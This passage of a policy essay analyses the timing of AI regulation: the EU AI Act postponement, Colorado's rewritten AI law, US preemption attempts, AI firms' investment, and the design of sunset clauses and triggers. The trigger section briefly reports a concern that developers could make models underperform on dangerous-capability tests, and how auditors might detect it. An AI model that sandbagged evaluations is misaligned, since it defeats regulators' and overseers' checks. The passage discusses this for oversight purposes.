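Negotiators had expected to agree in late April 2026, but a dispute over the list of regulated products delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal in early May, and Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that the member states' representatives confirmed it on May 13. Parliament adopted the text on June 16 and the Council on June 29. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the EU's Official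 Journal on July 24 and took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline. It dropped the link to standards and set fixed dates.

| Duty | Original start | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | Six months after standards or guidance are ready, by December 2, 2027 at the latest | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | 12 months after standards or guidance are ready, by August 2, 2028 at the latest | August 2, 2028 |
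| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | February 2, 2027 | December 2, 2026 |

Companies thus spent eight months without legal certainty about the date, although the deal in May removed much of the doubt.

### What the EU did not postpone

The act's general start date of August 2, 2026 stayed the same, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) stressed. From that day, developers of new generative AI systems had to mark their output as AI-generated. The act's original bans on certain uses of AI had applied since February 2025.

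Developers of general-purpose models gained no extra time either. Their duties already applied, and on August 2, 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

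The postponement law also bans selling or using AI systems in the EU to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, from December 2, 2026. The ban covers general image tools if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer hasn't taken reasonable precautions. It started less than five months after the law was signed. Legislators already understood this harm, so they had little to gain from waiting.

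### The reasons for waiting and the objections

The European Parliament and Council said they set new dates because the standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. A company can't easily prove that its hiring software is accurate enough if no standard sets the required accuracy. Applying the rules on the original dates would have raised costs significantly.

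Politicians also wanted to help European business. A minister from Cyprus called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union" in *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The European Commission estimated that its whole package of changes would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million, which is less than €1 for each person in the EU. The estimate doesn't show how much of the saving comes from the later dates.

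The Commission did not carry out a formal impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and that there were no policy options worth comparing. The second claim is hard to accept, because legislators could have kept the original dates, chosen a shorter delay, or postponed only the duties that depended on missing standards. The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and the EDPS, raised the last option in the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), asking legislators to consider keeping the timetable for some duties, such as those on transparency.

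The authorities accepted that some of the reasons for delay were at least partly objective and outside the Commission's control. But they worried about people's rights while AI was changing so fast, and about whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty. The final law addressed the second concern by setting fixed dates.

The Commission did not expect its proposal to change the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the duties and the systems they covered would stay the same. This reasoning leaves out harm that occurs during the delay. A job applicant whom a biased system rejects in early 2027 may still have a claim under discrimination law, but the act's high-risk duties will not yet be in force to help prevent the rejection.

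### What the extra time is for

The EU will learn from the delay, but mostly about how to comply. According to the recitals, which set out the reasons for the law, experience with the parts already in force can inform the rest. The experience they cite is that standards were late, authorities were set up late, and the burden was heavier than expected. They do not justify the new dates by a need for better evidence of how much harm high-risk systems cause.

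Some sources of such evidence will also become available later. The law gives national authorities until August 2, 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, four months before the first high-risk duties start. The Commission planned to have an EU-level sandbox from 2028. The postponed duties also include documentation, which could have shown authorities how high-risk systems performed in use.

A delay can be worthwhile even if lawmakers learn nothing about harm from it, provided it makes the rule much cheaper. Suppose the legislature in the two-period example postpones the rule by one period and then imposes it whatever happens. The public loses 30 in expected protection, and the cost of the rule would have to fall from 50 to about 22 to make up for that loss. Finished standards may well reduce the cost of complying with the AI Act, but the Commission's estimate doesn't show whether they would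 reduce it by a similar proportion.

### Products released before the deadline

High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Selling one unit before then exempts every later unit of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless, but the exemption for other systems has no end date.

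The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected that postponing the duties would exempt more systems. Hiring software that first goes on sale in March 2027 would have had to comply under the original dates, but is now exempt. For AI in regulated products, the cut-off for exemption appears to move by two years, from August 2026 to August 2028, although the duties themselves moved by only one year.

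The exemption grows in this way even if no developer changes its plans, but it also gives developers a reason to release products early. Suppose complying would cost a developer €2 million, and releasing its product before testing is complete would cost €500,000 in repairs and lost customers. If the design will stay the same, releasing early saves a net €1.5 million. If there is an 80 percent chance that a redesign will soon end the exemption, the expected saving on compliance is only €400,000, which is less than the €500,000 cost of releasing early, so the developer should finish testing. The incentive is therefore strongest for products that rarely change, such as an AI component in a lift, and weaker for software that developers rebuild every few months.

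The exemption can also discourage developers from making an exempt system safer if the change is large enough to bring the system under the full rules.

Legislators treated other duties more strictly. Generative AI systems that were on the market before August 2, 2026 must mark their output from December 2, so rushing a release delayed the duty by only four months. The ban on non-consensual intimate images covers both old and new systems, so developers gain nothing by releasing a system early.

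### Colorado's three start dates

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators delayed it to June 30, 2026, and then replaced it with a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Critics complained from the start that the act was too broad, burdened local businesses and left them unsure how to comply, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* reports that legislators tried to amend it in 2025 but failed in both the regular session and a special one. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) links the eventual rewrite to criticism from the federal government and Polis.

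Colorado's new law no longer requires companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run risk-management programmes or carry out impact assessments. Developers must instead disclose a tool's intended and harmful uses and the kinds of data they trained it on, and explain how customers should oversee it. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* adds that each company is now liable only for its own share of fault, whereas under the old act one company could have had to pay for everyone's.

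Colorado's legislators used the extra time to change the rule, which is consistent with the theory of option value. But they learned mainly about the cost of compliance and the strength of the opposition. Because the 2024 act never applied, nobody found out whether its impact assessments would have prevented discrimination.

Colorado's new act still leaves some important details unsettled. The old act covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in decisions about matters such as jobs and health care. The new one covers tools that "materially influence" those decisions, which isn't obviously clearer. The attorney general's rules will clarify the disclosure duties, but Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* notes that the rules aren't due until the day the law takes effect, so companies could have no time to prepare.

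### Attempts to override state laws

Companies in every state have also had to consider that Congress might cancel state AI laws. In 2025, the original version of a large federal budget bill would have blocked such laws for ten years. Hung (2026) argues that it would have threatened city ordinances too. Congress voted overwhelmingly against the ban, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, but House members then tried to add a similar one to the annual defence bill. LawAI, a legal research group, thought that attempt was unlikely to succeed and expected the argument to continue.

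The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, distinguishes a moratorium, which pauses state laws, from federal preemption, which replaces them with federal law. Preemption can settle which rules companies must follow, while a moratorium postpones that decision, because the state laws can return when it ends and Congress may not have passed anything to replace them.

In December 2025 the White House tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order. JD Supra describes the result as "managed conflict", in which states keep their authority while federal agencies argue that existing law is sufficient. AI laws took effect or expanded in several states in 2026, including California, Texas and New York, so not every state delayed its rules as Colorado did.

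The most ambitious federal bill came in June 2026 from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Even if the bill had passed, a company that started developing a two-year product when the freeze began could have faced the state laws again a year after launch.

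The president's position was unclear during the fall. He dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity, the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). In early November he said he didn't mind "guardrails" if they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). These statements may be consistent if he would accept only light rules, but a company couldn't tell from them which bill he would sign.

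By September, members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI, though McDaniel (2026) warned in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that regulation might take a while. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned AI's effect on electricity bills.

Democrats then won both houses and will take control in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new members to want heavy regulation but notes that the president can veto any bill. He hopes this will produce a light law aimed at the main concerns. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the differences between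 states. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so a broad law would need support from both parties. A narrow federal law therefore seems more likely than a broad one, but companies have little basis for predicting when it would pass or what it would require.

### What companies could predict

| Question | EU high-risk duties | Colorado's AI law | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a rule come? | Almost certainly | Probably, subject to a lawsuit and a possible federal override | Unclear |
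| When? | Unclear for eight months, then fixed | Three dates in two years | Unclear |
| What would it require? | Main duties known since 2024, but standards missing | Duties rewritten, with details still to come | Proposals ranged from a bare moratorium to regular audits |

A company usually loses less money when it is unsure of the date a rule takes effect than when it is unsure what the rule will require. Suppose a company in the EU spent €1 million to comply by August 2026 and was then given 16 more months. If its work still meets the final standards, it has lost only the interest on that money, about €67,000 at 5 percent a year. A company in Colorado that spent $1 million on impact assessments may have lost most of it, unless it can use the assessments in another state or to defend itself against a discrimination claim.

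Some of the EU's duties also changed. The final law took machinery out of the act's direct scope, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements under machinery law. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the final law, they only have to take measures to support such knowledge.

A company that prepared early may also be at a disadvantage to one that didn't. In the EU, a rival that ignored the original deadline can sell an exempt product for years without paying to comply. That gives both companies a reason to wait the next time lawmakers set a deadline.

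### Why companies may stop believing deadlines

Suppose preparing on time costs a company €1 million. If it doesn't prepare and the deadline holds, rushing to comply costs €1.5 million. If it doesn't prepare and lawmakers postpone the rule, it expects to pay only €500,000 later, because they may drop some of the duties. The company should prepare only if it thinks the deadline is more than 50% likely to hold.

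The company's belief will depend on what lawmakers have done before. Suppose reliable lawmakers postpone 10 percent of their deadlines, unreliable ones postpone 60 percent, and the company is initially 80 percent sure that its lawmakers are reliable. Bayes' rule then gives the following figures.

| Postponements so far | Chance that the lawmakers are reliable | Chance that the next deadline holds |
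|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| One | 40% | 60% |
| Two | 10% | 45% |

The company should prepare for the first two deadlines but not the third. If many companies doubt the third deadline and don't prepare for it, lawmakers will find as it approaches that industry isn't ready, which gives them a reason to postpone again.

A delay is weak evidence that lawmakers will delay again if they have since solved the problem that caused it. A delay caused by missing standards is more worrying, because the standards could still be missing in 2027. The Commission's original plan would have allowed for a modest delay in the standards by starting the duties only once support was ready, subject to final dates. Under the adopted law, the duties start on fixed dates whether or not the standards are ready, unless legislators step in again. The European Parliament and Council urged the Commission to have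 the supporting measures in place in time "to avoid further delays".

The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) advised companies not to let the new dates slow their preparations. In the summer of 2027, companies will get some evidence of whether that is good advice. The Commission must publish guidelines on how the act fits with product safety law by August 1, and guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale by September 2, three months before the first duties start. If it misses those deadlines, companies will have good reason to expect another postponement.

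## What AI firms do while rules are unsettled

The companies that build most AI data centres spent more than ever while lawmakers in Brussels, Denver and Washington kept changing their plans, even though unsettled rules should make firms postpone investments they can't reverse. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had capital spending of about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and planned $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026.

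Those four firms develop large AI models, rent computing power to other developers, or do both. A hospital or retailer that adopts AI usually buys the model from someone else and is seldom racing to be first. Unsettled rules may therefore slow adopters even if they hardly affect developers.

### Why the boom doesn't refute the theory

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four companies raised their combined spending plans for 2026 from a little over $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in October. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but attributed the cut to late deliveries of capacity from other companies. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each spent more on capital that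 quarter than their operations brought in as cash.

Nobody knows what these four companies would have spent under settled rules. Researchers studying the US mortgage rule could compare banks that were more uncertain with banks that were less so, but the four companies all face much the same rules.

The disputed rules may also have little effect on a data centre's earnings. In the earlier example of a firm choosing when to invest, waiting made sense only if a strict rule would cut yearly earnings by more than 70 percent compared with a light one. Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk duties mostly concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring. A data centre can run a coding assistant as easily as hiring software, so strict hiring rules would remove only a small part of its earnings. A limit on the computing power developers may use for training would threaten those earnings much more, but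 the companies may have thought it unlikely while the White House was attacking state laws and the EU was postponing its own rules.

Customers' orders explain part of the boom. S&P Global (2025) reports that in the fall of 2025, contracted future work totaled $200 billion for Amazon's cloud business, $155 billion for Google's, and $392 billion for Microsoft, though Microsoft's figure covers all its commercial products. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that demand was still strong a year later. A company with signed contracts loses revenue if it waits. But Alphabet planned to spend up to $205 billion in 2026, more than its cloud business's backlog a few months earlier, so it must also have been building for its own products or for orders it hadn't yet received. Tax law helped too, since US companies can now deduct the full cost of new equipment at once.

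### How a race can remove the reason to wait

Fear of being overtaken is another possible explanation, because a firm that could lose a project to a rival has less reason to wait.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a more extreme case. Two players, which could be companies or countries, are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the slower player gets a share *S*. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The player that deploys first can expect

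(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and the other can expect

*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

A catastrophe would hurt a player that holds back as much as the one that deploys, so its expected cost, (1 − π)*D*, does not affect the choice between leading and following. Leading is better than following once *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π]. But the leader expects to gain from deployment only once *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π]. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region" because players in it deploy even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody had.

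Suppose *I* is 100, *D* is 1,000, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and the slower player gets nothing. Each player prefers to lead if the system is worth more than 125, but the leader expects a gain only if it is worth more than 375. At a value of 200, the leader expects to lose 140 and the follower 200, so both prefer to lead. Doubling *D* leaves the first threshold at 125 but raises the second to 625, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of values at which players race at an expected loss, without making them less willing to race.

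Tan's proof contains an algebra slip in the condition for the region to exist. The correct condition is that *D* is greater than *SI*/[(1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)], so if the slower player gets nothing, any shared catastrophe is enough. The formula also implies that sharing the prize would help. In the example, the region disappears if the slower player gets 40 percent of the system's value. Tan also suggests making developers liable for unsafe deployment, but concedes that enforcement would fail after an existential disaster.

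Developers that trust their own safety work more than their rivals' have even more reason to deploy quickly. In the example, a developer that believes its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent should deploy first even if the system would earn nothing. Tan sees this reasoning in public remarks by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

All of this assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. In Tan's model, a system is more likely to be safe if researchers have had longer to work on it, so both players would benefit if one's restraint persuaded the other to hold back. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can last if the players choose it before the race begins and the expected harm exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan also compares payoffs at a single moment and leaves estimating the value of the option to wait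 to later research. The model therefore shows why a racer might ignore that option, but not how much value the racer loses by doing so.

The cancellation doesn't apply to regulatory risk. If a strict rule made new data centres unprofitable, a company that hadn't built any would escape the loss. Racing can only explain why developers build despite unsettled rules if they expect to lose more by falling behind than by building too much. If racing is the main cause, a company should raise its spending plans when a rival does, even if its own orders haven't changed. Researchers could test this with each company's plans and order books.

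### One paused data centre

At least one developer has cited regulation when pausing a project. On April 9, 2026, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a data-centre project it had announced the previous September. The company said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The project was to start with 8,000 AI chips and could have grown to 31,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identifies the regulation as copyright rules for AI.

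*OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* (The National, 2026) reports that Ben Spencer, an opposition politician, took the pause as proof that "regulatory uncertainty" was driving companies away. But OpenAI's statement mentioned only "regulation", and a company can object to a rule without being uncertain about it.

OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before a stock-market listing, so expensive electricity, copyright rules or a need to save money could each have led to the announcement. OpenAI had a reason to emphasize the first two, because blaming British policy puts pressure on the government, while admitting to a shortage of money might worry investors. The statement shows that OpenAI thought regulation was worth mentioning, but not that the project would have gone ahead under settled rules. Testing that would require OpenAI's own estimates of the project's return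 with cheaper power and with settled copyright law.

Claims about the economic harm from Colorado's original AI Act deserve even less weight. The Colorado Sun opinion article *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) says the act helped start an exodus of technology companies and cites an estimate that it put $5.5 billion of the state's output at risk. The evidence for the exodus comes from a foundation linked to the state's main business lobby, and the $5.5 billion is a forecast rather than a measured loss.

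### What managers say they would do

The most direct evidence on adopters comes from an experiment. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,245 managers in August 2019 at US health care, transport and retail businesses with at least 50 employees. About a fifth, the control group, read a short text about AI's promise and problems that didn't mention regulation. The rest read a similar text that described one of four kinds of rule. All the managers then said how many business processes they would use AI for in the coming year (3.4 on average) and how they would divide an AI budget.

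| What managers read about | Planned use of AI, compared with the control group | Share of AI budget for strategy |
|---|---|---|
| A general AI bill requiring companies to disclose their systems' effects | 16% lower | Up 3 points |
| Their own industry's regulator | No significant change | Up 2.2 points |
| Existing law, such as negligence and discrimination law | Lower by slightly more than for the general bill | Up 2.7 points |
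| California's privacy law | Lower, but significant only with full controls | No change |

Small firms accounted for most of the drop in planned use. The evidence is weak for Lee and colleagues' conclusion that rules aimed at one industry discourage adoption less than general ones. Transport managers in the second group read that their regulator wanted to remove barriers and issue voluntary guidance, which would add little or no burden. Among retail managers, reading about their own regulator reduced planned use by about as much as reading about the general bill.

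The experiment can't separate the effect of a strict rule from that of an uncertain one. Most of the texts gave 2020 as the year the rule would take effect, so they didn't test doubt about timing. A manager who read about the general bill might have expected high costs, or might not have known what to expect. The reminder about existing law comes closest to a test of uncertainty, because the law hadn't changed. Lee and colleagues attribute that result to doubt about how courts would apply the law to AI, but some managers may just have remembered that somebody could sue them.

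A better experiment would keep the average cost of the rule the same across groups. One group would read that compliance will certainly cost $100,000, and another that it is equally likely to cost nothing or $200,000. Any difference in planned adoption would then be due to uncertainty.

The results are also weak evidence about safety spending. Managers rated AI safety as more important after reading any of the four texts, but the survey had no budget line for safety or ethics. *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), the published version, describes the extra money for strategy in its abstract as "including ethical issues". But the 2019 paper defines that budget line as developing an AI strategy that fits the company's overall business strategy, which is broad enough to cover almost anything. The extra money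 came mainly from staff training and AI software purchases, and the total AI budget did not change significantly.

In a later Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the same researchers stress that they measured intentions and not behaviour. They also caution that a rule might slow firms that use AI while encouraging those that produce it to invest in neglected areas.

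### Trying AI before committing to it

An adopter can also run a small trial, a choice that the experiment did not offer. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, by a venture capital investor, compares three options: running a trial, deploying AI at once, and waiting. The trial earns nothing, but it teaches the firm how to use AI. The paper covers firms that are unsure how fast AI will improve, but the same method works if they are unsure about a rule.

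Suppose a company can spend $100,000 to deploy AI that will earn $40,000 this year. With next year's better models, AI will earn $180,000 under a light rule or $60,000 under a strict one, with equal probability. A system installed today would capture 80 percent of the increase. A pilot costs $5,000 and would make a system installed next year 20 percent more productive. The table compares this situation with one in which lawmakers announce a moderate rule today and AI is certain to earn $120,000 next year.

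| Choice today | Expected value, rule unsettled | Value, moderate rule announced |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | $44,000 | $44,000 |
| Run a pilot | $53,000 | $39,000 |
| Wait | $40,000 | $20,000 |

AI earns the same on average under the moderate rule as it does while the rule is unsettled, so the differences come from uncertainty alone. Uncertainty doesn't affect the value of deploying, but it makes a pilot or a delay more valuable, because a company that hasn't deployed can drop the project if the rule is strict. This company should deploy under the moderate rule but run a pilot while the rule is unsettled. A survey that counted only full deployments would not show that the company was still spending money to learn.

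Rapid progress can delay adoption even when no rule is pending. In this example, faster progress would make waiting more attractive relative to deploying if an installed system captured less than half of each improvement in AI. The paper cites Gandhi and colleagues, who found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut investment after a popular AI assistant launched in late 2022. They attribute this partly to the value of waiting. A company that still hasn't adopted AI in 2026 may likewise be waiting for better models rather than for legislation.

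The model leaves out competition, so it suits a hospital better than a developer that fears losing its market.

### Strict and uncertain rules in Europe

The dates when a law is adopted and takes effect can help separate the effects of strictness from those of uncertainty in investment data. The EU adopted its data protection law, the GDPR, in 2016, but firms did not have to comply until 2018. Before 2016 they did not know the final text, and for the next two years they knew it but were not yet bound by it.

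NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows that after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, US investors went from about 80 deals a month with EU start-ups to about 50, while their monthly deals with US start-ups rose from 200 to about 350. European investors made fewer deals with both EU and US start-ups. If the declines came mainly after 2018, compliance costs or doubt about enforcement would be the likelier causes, since the law's text had long been settled. But a European privacy law doesn't obviously explain why European investors made fewer deals with American start-ups, so something else may also have contributed.

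Even after a law's text is settled, it can be hard to tell whether firms are reacting to its strictness or to uncertainty about what it requires. Firms subject to the GDPR shifted from radically new products to smaller improvements, and Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen suggest that some did so because they weren't sure how to comply. They also cite research covering 61 countries, in which firms heavily exposed to EU markets lost an average of 8 percent of their profits after the law took effect, while large IT service companies saw no significant decline.

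The EU's AI Act did not reduce AI patenting in Europe, according to *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026). In data on 4.7 million European patent applications, the EU outperformed the United States in AI. Patenting followed the build-up of EU policy over several years rather than the date a law took effect.

This may be better evidence about uncertainty than about strictness. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so data released in February 2026 can include few filings from after the act's adoption in 2024. They better cover the previous three years, when the act was still a proposal and companies didn't know its final content. But the EU was also subsidizing technology in those years, including €43 billion for computer chips, which may have hidden a negative effect. Patents measure invention, so they wouldn't show whether a retailer,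 for example, had put off adopting AI.

None of these studies isolates the effect of an unsettled AI rule on adoption or venture funding. The EU's postponement would make a good test. From November 2025 until the summer of 2026, companies knew most of the high-risk duties but not when they would start. Researchers could compare funding for start-ups that make hiring software, which the duties cover, with funding for similar start-ups whose products the duties don't cover. The same comparison in Colorado would measure the effect of doubt about both what the rule would require and when it would start. Surveys by companies that sell compliance software are a poor substitute, because those companies profit if their customers are worried.

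### What developers spend on safety

Listed companies must report their capital spending, but not how much of it goes toward making their AI safer. The best-known figure for a developer's safety spending comes from a promise OpenAI made in July 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling future superintelligent systems. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after the team's two leaders resigned. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing power.

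Tan treats the team's closure as a sign that developers are giving up safety for speed. That may be right, but the closure doesn't show that OpenAI's total safety spending fell, because OpenAI could have moved the work and computing power to other teams.

Developers' voluntary commitments are easier to track because they are public. In July 2023, while Congress and the White House were considering AI rules, seven companies promised the White House they would test their systems before release and protect unreleased model weights. The companies intended these promises to last until regulation covered the same issues. President Trump revoked the previous administration's main order on AI safety in January 2025. That April, OpenAI revised its safety policy to let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

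The sequence fits the theory that companies promise more when a law looks likely, but it fits a race between companies equally well, because OpenAI's new clause concerns what rivals do. A settled rule may have had a clearer effect. In the summer of 2025, as the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply. Meta refused to sign, although the same duties applied to it.

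None of this shows whether unsettled rules cause firms to spend more or less on safety. A company can also promise safety work without spending anything, or spend more without announcing it. To measure the effect, a regulator would have to collect yearly figures from each developer on the money, staff time and computing power it uses for safety. The figures should list filters separately from secure facilities and long-term research, because the coal-plant evidence suggests that uncertainty changes which kind of safety measure firms choose.

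Researchers could then look at safety spending before and after an event that suddenly changed the odds of a rule, such as an election or a veto, and compare developers the rule would cover with those it wouldn't. California's 2025 law on advanced AI draws one such line, since its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Very few developers are close to that threshold, so the comparison would be rough. Someone independent would also have to check the figures, because a developer that hopes to avoid a law has a reason to count ordinary engineering as safety work.

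## Rules that can be tightened or relaxed later

A lawmaker can also make a rule now and keep the ability to change it, as the US National Institutes of Health did when it relaxed its recombinant-DNA guidelines. Molk and Rowell (2016), in *Reregulation and the Regulatory Timeline*, compare such a rule to a share held with a put option, the right to sell the share at a set price. If the rule works badly, the regulator can limit the loss by switching to another, just as the shareholder can by selling.

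In their example, one policy is certain to produce $300 million in benefits, while another has an even chance of producing $500 million or nothing. The certain policy is better on average, by $300 million to $250 million. But a regulator who tries the risky policy and sees it fail can switch to the certain one. If switching costs *q* million dollars, trying the risky policy first is worth ½ × 500 + ½ × (300 − *q*), or 400 − *q*/2, million dollars on average. The regulator should therefore try it first unless switching costs more than $200 million.

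Molk and Rowell advise regulators to avoid rules that are so expensive to reverse that they are permanent in practice. They acknowledge that firms make fewer long-term investments when they expect rules to change. If the lost investment is large enough, a fixed rule is better. Lawmakers can reduce this loss by telling firms in advance when or why a rule might change.

### Sunset clauses and review dates

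A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, so firms know when the rule could lapse but not whether it will. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the rule by a set date, but the rule continues unless lawmakers change it. Firms then know when a change is most likely, but not what the reviewers will recommend or whether anyone will act on their advice.

The choice between them matters most when lawmakers do nothing. In the earlier two-period example, the rule had a 0.3 chance of being needed and cost 50. Suppose 20 of that is for setting the rule up and 15 is for running it in each period, after discounting. Lawmakers learn before the second period whether the technology is harmful, but they may not act on what they learn.

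| Chance that lawmakers act on the evidence | Wait, then make the rule if needed | Rule now, expires unless renewed | Rule now, continues unless repealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17.1 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 50% | 8.6 | 6.3 | 12.3 |
| 0% | 0 | −5 | 7 |

If lawmakers are certain to act, a rule with a sunset clause is worth the same as one that continues by default. If they have an even chance of acting, the rule that continues is worth about twice as much, and even waiting is better than the sunset clause. This is because a needed rule that lapses exposes people to harm of 100, whereas an unnecessary rule that survives wastes only 15. In this example, the sunset clause is better than waiting only if lawmakers are more than about 93 percent likely to renew a rule that proves necessary.

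The US Congress often fails to act. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that only 27 of its bills became law in 2023. Congress let a ten-year ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004, but in 2006 it made most of the expiring surveillance powers in the Patriot Act permanent. Opponents can end a rule with a sunset clause by blocking the vote to renew it, but if the rule has a review clause instead, they have to win a vote to repeal it. A sunset clause is therefore riskiest when a powerful industry dislikes the rule, though it may still be worth accepting if the rule couldn't pass otherwise.

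A sunset clause can also discourage lasting safety measures. In the earlier example, the coal plant's owner would pay up to $120 million for a scrubber if the strict rule were certain to last, but at most $50 million if the rule had an even chance of lapsing.

The case for an expiry date is stronger when a rule is likely to become obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock note that changing the threshold would have required a new bill, whereas an agency could have updated a definition much faster. An earlier version of the bill had a more flexible definition, but Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the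 fixed figure to reassure start-ups that the law wouldn't cover them. The figure gave firms more certainty but made the rule less flexible.

A review can also fail because the reviewers can't change the part that needs changing. The EU's AI Act requires regular reviews and lets officials update its annexes but not its core definitions. The act regulates models rather than the companies that make them, so developers often can't tell whether a modified model counts as a new one. If a review concluded that the law should cover companies instead, the EU would have to amend the act itself.

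### Triggers announced in advance

A trigger brings a rule into force when a specified event occurs, such as a model passing a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Firms know what the rule will require and what will activate it, but not when. They should prefer this to a rule with a known date but unknown content. Similarly, the EU's delay probably cost prepared companies less than Colorado's rewrite did.

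The trigger has to be clear, though. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents, under which a "critical" incident still had no settled definition four years later. A duty that depends on a "critical safety incident" in AI could have the same problem.

Someone also has to check whether the event has occurred. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would have to evaluate advanced models before release. Developers could release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. Making developers wait for CAISI to finish would prevent unevaluated releases, but an understaffed agency could then delay useful products for months, as the FDA did with new medical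 devices.

Developers might also manipulate the measurement. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, worries that companies could make their models underperform on tests where strong results would lead to stricter limits. It thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and using AI to search company records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

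Finally, whoever sets a trigger may remove it just before it would apply. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause development or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals continued. A trigger written into law would bind those rivals too and be harder to withdraw, but legislators who repeatedly postpone fixed dates could also rewrite a trigger.

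### Radical optionality

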